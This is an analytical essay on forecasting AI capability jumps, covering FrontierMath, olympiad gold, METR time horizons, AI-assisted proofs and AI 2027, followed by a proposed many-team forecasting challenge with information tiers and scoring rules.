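Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people did better because they took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. If this is right, much of the error in other people's forecasts was learning error, because the graphs were public. The pooled forecasts in 2022 did not beat trend extrapolation, but this fits Nardo's explanation only loosely because the comparison was not limited to AI. Even a forecaster committed to extrapolation in early 2025 still had to choose which trend to use.

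A general rule such as "expect more progress than seems plausible" would not have reliably improved forecasts. It would have helped with MATH and FrontierMath in these contests, made little difference to the survey's accuracy on RE-Bench, and made forecasts worse for SWE-bench Verified and the price of hydrogen. A correction is evidence of correctable bias only if it is stated before the outcomes are known and then improves forecasts on new questions.

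Bad luck alone is still unlikely to explain the repeated underestimates, mainly because the misses were so large. AI systems achieved results that superforecasters had considered unlikely in 2022, and later a FrontierMath score that most experts in 2025 had not expected before 2030. The number of misses is weaker evidence. If forecasters' medians were unbiased and the three periods were independent, all three results would be above the median one time in eight, and the periods covered by Steinhardt's forecasts, the 2022 tournament and LEAP partly overlap. Some of the error probably came from failing to use public information well. How much is unclear, because progress also sped up during these years, and each acceleration could surprise even a well-calibrated forecaster.

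## Particular jumps and what was forecast beforehand

To explain how a particular surprise came about, we need to know what people forecast before the gain, what was public at the time, and what only the developer knew. Overall accuracy figures don't include these details. We can examine four famous gains from 2024 to 2026 this way, along with *AI 2027*, which forecast faster progress for its first year than actually occurred.

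### o3 and FrontierMath, December 2024

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, when no model could solve more than 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 25.2%.

Only six weeks passed between the two announcements, so there was little time for anyone to publish a forecast. The closest thing to one is the AI 2025 survey. Respondents who answered before o3 gave a median forecast of roughly 28% for the end of 2025, so they expected a year of progress to produce about the score that OpenAI reported within weeks.

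Outsiders knew from o1, three months before o3, that reasoning training could greatly improve mathematics scores. They did not know that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding, which became public on the day o3 was announced. OpenAI also had access to most of the hardest problems and their solutions. Knowing about the funding might have led outsiders to raise their forecasts a little. The most useful information was o3's test results, and anyone at OpenAI who had seen them had little left to forecast.

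It is hard to say whether this was a capability jump as defined earlier, because a benchmark that is six weeks old has no trend to extend. The simplest substitute is to assume that the best score would have stayed at 2%. The size of the gain then depends on which score for o3 we use:

| Score for o3 | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25.2%, announced by OpenAI in December 2024 | 23.2 | 2.8 |
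| About 10%, from Epoch AI's test in April 2025 | 8 | 1.7 |
| About 7%, a second figure in OpenAI's chart, probably for one attempt per problem | 5 | 1.3 |

With a margin of ten points, o3's result on FrontierMath counts as a jump only if OpenAI's main figure is used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version in December and that the number of problems in FrontierMath had changed by April. The scores may therefore all be accurate but not comparable.

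Some people also wrongly concluded from the December score that o3 would "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written in early 2025. The smaller o3-mini then scored 32% on FrontierMath using a programming tool, but to the author's knowledge it could not solve any recent olympiad problem. FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, whereas olympiad problems require written proofs. A forecaster who knew the FrontierMath score exactly could still have been badly wrong about olympiad performance, in either direction.

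### Olympiad gold, July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that their models had scored 35 of the 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year.

Well-known forecasts of this result date from about three years earlier. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had argued for years about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. In a February 2022 post, Christiano, who expected gradual progress, recorded his own estimate of the chance of gold by the 2025 contest as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

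The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be the better forecaster of AI should now think it about 67% likely to be Yudkowsky. The same calculation favours the 2022 experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7. The result doesn't show that a forecast of 8% was unreasonable in 2022, since about one in twelve events with that probability should happen.

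By mid-2025 forecasters had much more evidence. In July 2024, Google DeepMind had announced that its specialised mathematics systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold. Anyone who knew this had good reason to put the chance for 2025 far above 2.3%. But the failures of o3-mini suggested that general language models were still far from gold. OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model, so its staff had evidence that outsiders lacked. The predictability ceiling for this one outcome probably rose a lot between 2022 and June 2025, and it was higher inside the companies than outside.

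Whether the gain was a jump depends on which systems count. The best score by any AI system rose from 28 to 35 in a year, the equivalent of one more problem, but the rise among general language models was far larger. Two contests are also too few to establish a trend for comparison, and the difficulty of the problems changes every year. The gold threshold magnifies small differences. If both models had lost a single point, all the 2022 forecasts would have looked better, even though the models would have been almost as capable.

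### The time horizon speeds up

METR's time horizon has a longer history than either of these measures. The table gives the horizon of some leading models at success rates of 50% and 80%:

| Date | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes |
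| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 1 h 3 min |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos (preview) | – | 3 h 6 min |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | – |

These figures do not all come from the same tasks. METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the software around them. METR changed the tasks again in November. METR also revises individual estimates. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, and the 80% figure in the table dates from the same time.

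This case does have a reference trend from before the outcome, the seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, added that progress might have sped up in 2024. The faster doubling time was somewhere between three and five months, but it rested on only six data points. Here is what each rate would have predicted for November 2026, 20 months later, starting from 50 minutes:

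| Doubling time | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 hours |
| 5 months | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 85 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models reached up to 27 hours in November. That is 2.2 doublings above the seven-month trend, so it counts as a jump on that trend even with a margin of two doublings, but it is not a jump on a four-month trend. A forecaster in March 2025 could therefore have got very close by extending a trend in the public data, but only by choosing the right one. The data allowed several trends, and six points were too few to be sure which was right.

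The evidence stayed ambiguous for some time. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In early 2026, some observers expected a return to the old rate, because reinforcement learning already used so much compute that developers could not keep increasing that compute as quickly.

### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but by March Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March guess.

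But the new tasks make it hard to score either forecast. Cotra was guessing about "the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite" as it stood in March, and expected METR to struggle to create enough similar tasks of the necessary length. At that time, the suite had 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. If the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks that take people equally long, the same model will have a shorter horizon on them.

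A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. A horizon can be estimated without the long tasks by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours, using models that have both an index score and a measured horizon. For the best models on 1 September 2026, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was larger. Even the smaller ratio would give a 50% horizon of about 147 hours. The March guess therefore looks right on an extrapolation of the old scale, while the January forecast looks right on the new tasks. The extrapolation goes far beyond the tasks used to set the scale, so it can't show which was right.

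Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of growth that the experts expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

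The experts' median implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months. That was the rate from 2019 to early 2025, although by then there was much more evidence for the faster rate. Their long-range forecasts implied even slower growth. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, but a horizon of 3.4 hours that kept doubling every seven months would get there in the autumn of 2027. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown. If not, part of the miss was learning error, since the information they needed was public.

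Anthropic's staff had the Mythos preview while the panel was still answering, which gave them a clear advantage over outsiders, but the size of the miss is uncertain. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and were wider for the newest models. A factor of two around the May measurement gives a range of about 1.5 to 6 hours. *How to game the METR plot* had earlier complained that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where all of 2025's frontier progress occurred. The estimates also depend on choices made in the analysis. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, more than the difference between the experts' median and the May result.

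### Do the horizons describe real work?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the time horizon is a poor guide to what AI can do at work, which would make accurate forecasts of it less useful. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models complete tasks for their own staff. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons converted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The September estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

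Other results support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

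Naam's critics object that the Epoch index may not be the right basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks that staff give a model can't be done, for example because a file is missing, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Impossible tasks would not explain slow growth so easily, unless their share was rising.

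A gap of this size would not be unusual, since METR had already reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. I would therefore treat Naam's figures as a second outcome for forecasters to predict, not as a correction to the first.

 

Someone can forecast METR's measure well and still be badly wrong about how much work AI will do inside a company.

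### Proofs of famous open problems, 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof while working with Claude. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news,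 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. By Alpöge's account, a person guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. LEAP had asked its panel about AI and these problems, so the proof can be compared with a dated forecasting question. There was no such question about unit distances, and few forecasters would have thought to ask one.

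How a question like LEAP's resolves depends heavily on its wording. If AI has to solve the problem alone, Alpöge's part in the work could rule out the Riemann proof, but if substantial help from AI is enough, the proof clearly counts. If the question requires the prize itself, resolution will take years, because the Clay Institute requires publication and then a two-year wait. The date is also not obvious, because OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven prize problems, in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

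Even with clear wording, this one event isn't enough to tell whether a panellist who had given a 10% chance used the information available in 2025 poorly. The September result is not a second independent event, because the same general improvement in AI mathematics probably produced both.

Outsiders had public signs that such results were becoming more likely, including the olympiad medals, the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores and the unit distance result. None of these showed which problem would be solved or in which month. The people working on the proofs knew more, at least towards the end.

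To count a proof as a capability jump, we need a scale to measure it on, such as the number of Millennium problems solved each year. Mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 25 years after the Clay Institute announced the prizes. At that rate, the chance of two or more solutions in a year would be about 1 in 1,300. This is strong evidence that the old rate no longer applied in 2026, but we can't infer from it what rate a well-informed forecaster should have expected.

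### *AI 2027*, which was too fast and then too slow

Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* had forecast, and later at about 75%, but the individual results were uneven:

| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
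| 80% time horizon, compared with the graph the team first shared | – | 0.66 times the forecast pace |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a central run of their model | – | 1.04 times the forecast pace |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss. The scenario predicted that the score would rise by 13 points from 72%, but it rose by only 2.5. The two rows for the time horizon differ because the original graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had assumed, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025.

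Many outsiders reached a similar verdict sooner. The scenario's graph projected an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August. A commenter on tdo's (2025) thread *tdko's Shortform* called this strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve and could not see how any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold that year. None did, but the Mythos preview passed three hours the following May, so progress was only months behind the curve.

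At 65% of the forecast pace, the scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team's own model, which allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In November 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. It estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) take this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of their original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such an acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. They all now expect an AI system in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human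 research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The scenario can be behind on benchmarks and ahead on acceleration, because these are different outcomes. The evidence for being ahead on acceleration is much weaker. Nobody measures acceleration directly, and METR's range for it was wide. Outsiders can check the SWE-bench Verified score, but because of Anthropic's redactions they have to take much of the acceleration estimate on trust.

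The forecast of less than 4% may have been a mistake in the model. Lifland and colleagues have begun looking for one but have not reached firm conclusions. Some of the surprise may also have been unavoidable for anyone outside Anthropic, because researchers there had months of internal results that the team lacked.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

These gains are famous largely because they were surprising, so the share that forecasters missed would overstate how unpredictable AI progress is. The many benchmark scores that rose about as much as expected received little coverage.

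Suppose forecasters badly miss a share q of all gains, and a missed gain is k times as likely as any other to end up on a list of notable cases. The share of misses on the list is then

kq / (kq + 1 − q).

If forecasters miss 10% of gains, and misses are 20 times as likely to be listed, 69% of the cases on the list will be misses. The share will also be 69% if forecasters miss 69% of gains and every gain is equally likely to be listed. Nobody knows how much more likely misses are to be listed, so we can't tell from the list whether the field is fairly predictable or very unpredictable. Adding *AI 2027* doesn't solve this, because it too was added after people knew how its first predictions had turned out.

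Selection can also make a single event look less predictable than it was. Suppose 100 famous open problems each have an independent 1% chance of being solved by AI in a given year. The chance that at least one is solved is 63%. Afterwards, people will discuss the problem that was solved and find that no sensible forecaster had given it more than about a 1% chance. But a forecaster who had said that some famous problem would probably be solved that year would have predicted most of what was predictable.

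The forecasts are selected too. People still discuss Christiano's and Yudkowsky's olympiad forecasts because the result was close to the point on which they disagreed. Comparisons of forecasts with results leave out forecasts that nobody recalls or wrote down. People can also keep looking for a trend that would have worked until they find one, as happened with the four-month doubling time.

We would learn little even from a fair sample of this size, because the cases are not independent. Reasoning training contributed to the o3 score, the olympiad medals and probably the faster growth of the time horizon, so a forecaster who underestimated reasoning training in 2024 could have missed all three.

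## Designing a many-team challenge for AI capability jumps

A challenge that fixed its questions in advance and gave many teams the same information would avoid the selection problem of a list of famous surprises. Nobody appears to have run or proposed one for capability jumps, although several contests have some of the necessary parts.

### The nearest existing contests

The closest competition is at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* sets out its rules. Teams submit a program that estimates the probability that a given AI system will answer a given question correctly. The organisers randomly assign whole benchmarks to a public training pool or a hidden test pool, and they score the programs by Brier score. Each program runs at six levels of information, receiving between 0 and 31 of a system's results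 on a hidden benchmark, so the contest also measures how much a few results improve the predictions. But the questions are about AI systems that already exist, so a team can do well without knowing how next year's models will differ.

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to forecasting. Eight AI agent systems received the results of small experiments, mostly training runs, and had to predict the hidden results of larger ones from the same series. An older contest, described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), required formulas that predict how well trained networks will do on new data. None of these involves a training method that nobody has used yet.

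Other contests are about the real future but don't control what participants know. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) announced a prize tournament in which some questions would resolve only after the organisers had paid the prizes. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* fixes its questions about benchmarks and revenue in advance but doesn't provide a shared data package. The proposed *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event* would use new tasks each year that developers had not seen beforehand, and would give forecasters yearly feedback.

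The design below is a new proposal that combines these parts.

### How a round would work

The organisers start by writing a rule for choosing measures. For example, a benchmark might qualify if it has at least two years of scores and the best score is between 10% and 70%. They then draw the measures at random from those that qualify. They also fix the date when they will read the scores, which models count, and what tools those models may use. Every chosen measure stays in the results whatever happens to it, so a benchmark whose scores barely move counts as much as one whose scores jump.

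The organisers should run the tests themselves, several times per model. Otherwise the size of a gain could depend on whose score people use, as it did with o3 on FrontierMath. The organisers can also add unpublished benchmarks and create a score history for each by testing older models on it before the round starts, provided those models are still available.

Next, the organizers would freeze a data package containing each model's release date, estimated training compute, past scores and the variation in those scores between repeated tests, along with an archive of research papers. Human teams will also have read the news, so the rules would have to allow anything that was public on the day of the freeze. A deadline two weeks later would limit how much newer information the teams could use.

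The reference trend is a published program that extends each measure's recent gains. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% and the trend adds 0.8 to the log-odds over the year, which predicts a score of 60%. With a margin of 0.7 in log-odds, a score of 75% or more is a capability jump. The margin could come from a backtest. If one in ten past results were more than 0.7 above the trend, about a tenth of future gains would count as jumps, as long as the future resembled the past.

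Each team gives a full probability distribution for every score. From this the organisers can read its median, its probability of a jump and its probability of no gain at all. A suitable way to score a distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the probability the team gave to a result of x or less, and y is the actual result. The term 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so lower is better. If the result is 75%, a forecast of exactly 70% scores 5 points, and one spread evenly between 60% and 80% scores 2.9. The organisers then divide each team's average score by the reference trend's average and subtract the ratio from one, so a team that matches the trend gets 0. The trend forecast also needs a spread, based on its past errors. As in the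 AI 2025 survey, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion, so the organisers have to keep it fixed.

After the deadline, the teams publish their code, or their reasons if they relied on judgement. The organisers can then run the same methods on next year's package to see whether they stay accurate.

Recruiting enough teams may be difficult. In a 2025 contest on detecting progress early in training, 128 teams registered but only 12 submitted a working entry, according to TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026). Variety in the teams' methods matters as much as the number of teams, because teams that extend the same curve will make the same mistakes.

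Prizes also need care, because a team that wants to win may do best by betting everything on one view of the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) explains this problem and quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning. Suppose sixty yes-or-no questions all depend on whether a new training method arrives, which has a 50% chance of happening. A team that answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. If one team answers as if the method is certain to arrive and another as if it is certain not to, one of them will get a perfect score of 0. The outcomes would then look perfectly predictable, although no team could have expected to beat 0.25.

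The best score is a trustworthy lower bound on the ceiling on forecasting accuracy only if the winning team repeats it on new questions that depend on different events. The organisers should also pay teams according to their scores, with no large prize for first place.

### Three tiers of information

The organisers can put the same questions to teams that have different information:

| Tier | What the teams receive |
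|---|---|
| Public | The shared data package |
| Developers' results | The public package, plus companies' internal scaling results and test scores |
| Planned methods | All of the above, plus descriptions of the training methods that companies intend to use |

Every team first forecasts from public data. The organisers then give the developers' results to some randomly chosen teams, and the planned methods as well to a random subset of those, and these teams forecast again. The other teams get no new data but have the same extra time to revise their forecasts, which shows how much of any improvement comes from thinking for longer.

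The difference in accuracy between tiers puts a price on the missing information, but only a rough one. Squared error is easier to break down than CRPS, so this invented example uses it, with an error of 100 for the reference trend:

| | Public | Developers' results | Planned methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team's squared error | 80 | 60 | 45 |
| Holdout R² | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Irreducible error | 60 | 50 | 30 |
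| Learning error | 20 | 10 | 15 |

The developers' results lower the irreducible error by 10 points and the planned methods then lower it by another 20, so the planned methods contained more useful information. The organisers can't tell this because they see only the top two rows. There, the developers' results seem to be worth 20 points and the planned methods 15, because the teams made worse use of the information in the planned methods.

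Meng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When their agents received all the results from smaller experiments, the eight systems had median R² values between 0.72 and 0.75. When the agents had to choose which experiments to buy, at prices that mostly reflected the compute used, these values fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. Agents that bought everything did about as well as when they received everything for free, so the drop came from what the other agents chose to buy. Spending more did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.57 with a median of 4% of the full cost, while DeepSeek V4 Flash spent about 18% and reached 0.24. Accuracy therefore fell both because the agents lacked useful results and because they chose poorly which ones to buy.

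Some evidence suggests that private results would help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well language models rank proposed changes to an AI system before anyone tries them. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation with the real results by 0.27. A developer can also fine-tune its small models on a task to estimate when larger ones will start to succeed at it without fine-tuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), this worked up to about four times the compute in advance on two benchmarks, but only about twice on two others. A new generation of models can use much more than four times the compute of the last, so even insiders may not be able to forecast far ahead.

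Companies are unlikely to give their results and plans to dozens of teams. A more realistic version would have a few employees and outside evaluators forecast inside each company, much as METR worked with Anthropic's internal evidence. Their forecasts could reveal the company's plans, so the forecasts would have to stay sealed until the models come out. At the deadline, the company would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast file, which would later prove that nobody had changed it without revealing its contents in the meantime. Because the private tiers would have so few teams, the organisers should compare average scores, or the same people's forecasts before and after they see the private information. Comparing top scores would be misleading, because the best of a hundred teams will have had more luck than the best of five.

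### Future models are a different population

Salganik and colleagues split their families at random, so the hidden families resembled the ones in the training data. The Stanford competition does the same with benchmarks. A challenge about future models can't use a random split, because every model released in 2027 will come after every model in a package frozen in 2026, and some may use methods that none of the earlier ones did. Tests by Ye and colleagues showed that a method can predict randomly missing results very accurately and still do badly on a model much larger than those it learned from.

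A further stage at the end of the year would provide some of the benefits of a random holdout. The organisers would reveal a random half of the year's results and ask the teams to predict the rest. The teams would then know roughly how much models had improved. If their squared error fell from 80 to 30, about 50 points of the original error would have come from things they could learn from the revealed results, such as a general speed-up. The other 30 would come mostly from differences between particular models and measures. This stage would need the unpublished benchmarks, because the teams could look up scores on the others.

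It would still not say how predictable the following year will be. For that, the organisers have to run the challenge again.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a round has 60 questions in six groups of ten, such as ten on mathematics and ten on programming. If results in the same group have a correlation of 0.5 and the groups are independent, the effective sample size is

60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10.9.

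The 60 questions carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Adding more questions to the same groups hardly helps:

| Groups | Questions per group | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 11.9 |
| 12 | 5 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 40 |

Now suppose a team's forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the results, or a squared correlation of 0.49. To find a 95% interval, we convert 0.7 to Fisher's z, a scale on which the sampling error is nearly normal:

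z = ½ ln((1 + 0.7) / (1 − 0.7)) = 0.867, with a standard error of 1/√(11 − 3) = 0.354.

The interval for z runs from 0.17 to 1.56, which corresponds to correlations from 0.17 to 0.92 and squared correlations from 0.03 to 0.84. The team's forecasts could therefore be anywhere from almost worthless to excellent. The calculation is rough because the formula for effective sample size was designed for averages. Some errors that would lower holdout R², such as forecasting 20 points too low on every question, also don't affect the squared correlation.

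With 100 independent cases, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.62, precise enough to be useful. At 11 cases a year, collecting that many would take about nine years.

Even 11 is probably too high, because one new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together. If results in different groups had a correlation of 0.2, the 60 questions would be equivalent to only about four independent ones. The best remedy is to choose measures that depend on different things, perhaps including robotics, speech and biology, rather than add another mathematics benchmark because it is easy to score. Comparisons between teams or tiers should be more precise than the scores themselves, since everyone faces the same questions and much of the luck cancels out. Meng and colleagues' 30 tasks came from 14 sources, and they were suitably cautious in treating the sources as the independent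 units when they calculated their intervals.

### Replaying the past with language models

Because each year yields so few independent results, researchers could replay earlier years. A language model whose training data end in mid-2023 should contain no information about o1 or o3. Researchers could give such models the public data of the time, ask them to forecast 2024, and score the forecasts immediately. Different models, prompts and search tools would take the place of teams.

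The most encouraging evidence comes from Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected 1,585 pairs of research ideas from conference papers and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in every pair appeared after the cutoff date of their main model, GPT-4.1. Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right 77% of the time. (The scoring was strict, because the model had to give the same answer when the ideas swapped places. Tossing a coin each time would score 25%.)

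This also shows that a shared failure is weak evidence that research results are unpredictable. Other leading models, including o3, did no better than the untuned GPT-4.1, and the majority vote of five experts was right on only 48.9% of 45 pairs about language processing. A system tuned on past results did much better overall, so a large part of the failure was learning error. The comparison with the experts is weaker than the overall result, since the tuned system was right on 64.4% of those pairs, or 29 against the experts' 22.

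Wen and colleagues also tested 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, where leakage was impossible. The system got 63.6% right, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%, so it may have done no better than chance. Picking the better of two ideas is also easier than predicting the size of a gain. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests. Its average error on papers from 2025 was 14.8 points, about as large as the margin for a jump in the earlier example.

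Old models are also weaker forecasters. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose training data end in 2021, on the same pairs, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. A replay of 2022 with models from 2021 would therefore contain a lot of learning error. Researchers could instead train a capable new model on old text alone, but they would need enough of that text.

Leakage is a more serious problem, because a model may have access to the answer it is supposed to forecast. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this happens. The choice of questions can reveal the answer. If a researcher in 2026 asks an old model whether AI will win olympiad gold before 2030, and can already score the forecast, the answer must be yes. Search engines with a date filter still return pages updated later, or rank old pages by what became important afterwards. Stated cutoff dates are unreliable too.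 One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, but when told its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month. Paleka and colleagues add that this could have been a guess from earlier news.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions because models have more information about events close to their training data. Equal accuracy before and after the cutoff doesn't prove a test is clean either, so GPT-5's similar average errors on benchmark scores (14.7 points for papers from 2023–2024 and 14.8 for those from 2025) are reassuring but not conclusive.

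Their analysis also suggests that leakage would be worst for capability jumps. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth. The remaining error is 1 − w of what it was, so the Brier score falls by a share of

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

If w is 0.3, about half of the squared error disappears. A forecast of 8% for olympiad gold, made without knowledge of the outcome, would become 36%, and its Brier score would drop from 0.85 to 0.41. For an event that the model already considered 90% likely, the score could improve by at most 0.01. The largest false improvements therefore come from surprising events that the press covered heavily, such as the famous jumps. Zhang and Stadie can estimate the effect by looking for a sudden change in accuracy at the cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training data could not have included the outcomes.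 Both methods need many questions, and there are few independent capability gains in any year. *Reading or Remembering* (2026), which tests models on economic history, had the same problem, because a single year had too few varied outcomes to tell whether a model had memorized individual quarters.

The language models would also not be equivalent to many independent teams. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, three such forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to 1.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so choosing better models may not help.

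The figure of 0.77 does not show how much of the error the models could have avoided, because Spiro's measure includes irreducible error. A better indication is the Metaculus community's Brier score on these questions, which was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. The three models agreed with each other but had about twice the community's error, although the community may have had more recent news. Teams of people can have the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that 14 of 58 epidemic forecasting models formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.86.

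A replay therefore can't reliably estimate how predictable 2024 was. It is best used as a rehearsal, to find badly worded questions, a faulty reference trend or a scoring rule that rewards gambling. Language models would be more useful as extra teams in the live version, where the outcomes haven't happened yet. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a live tournament in which 111 bots answered hundreds of forecasting questions. Its organisers hid the professional forecasters' answers from the bots to prevent copying, and an AI challenge should do the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that the best systems would now be serious competitors.

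### Objections to using the method for AI

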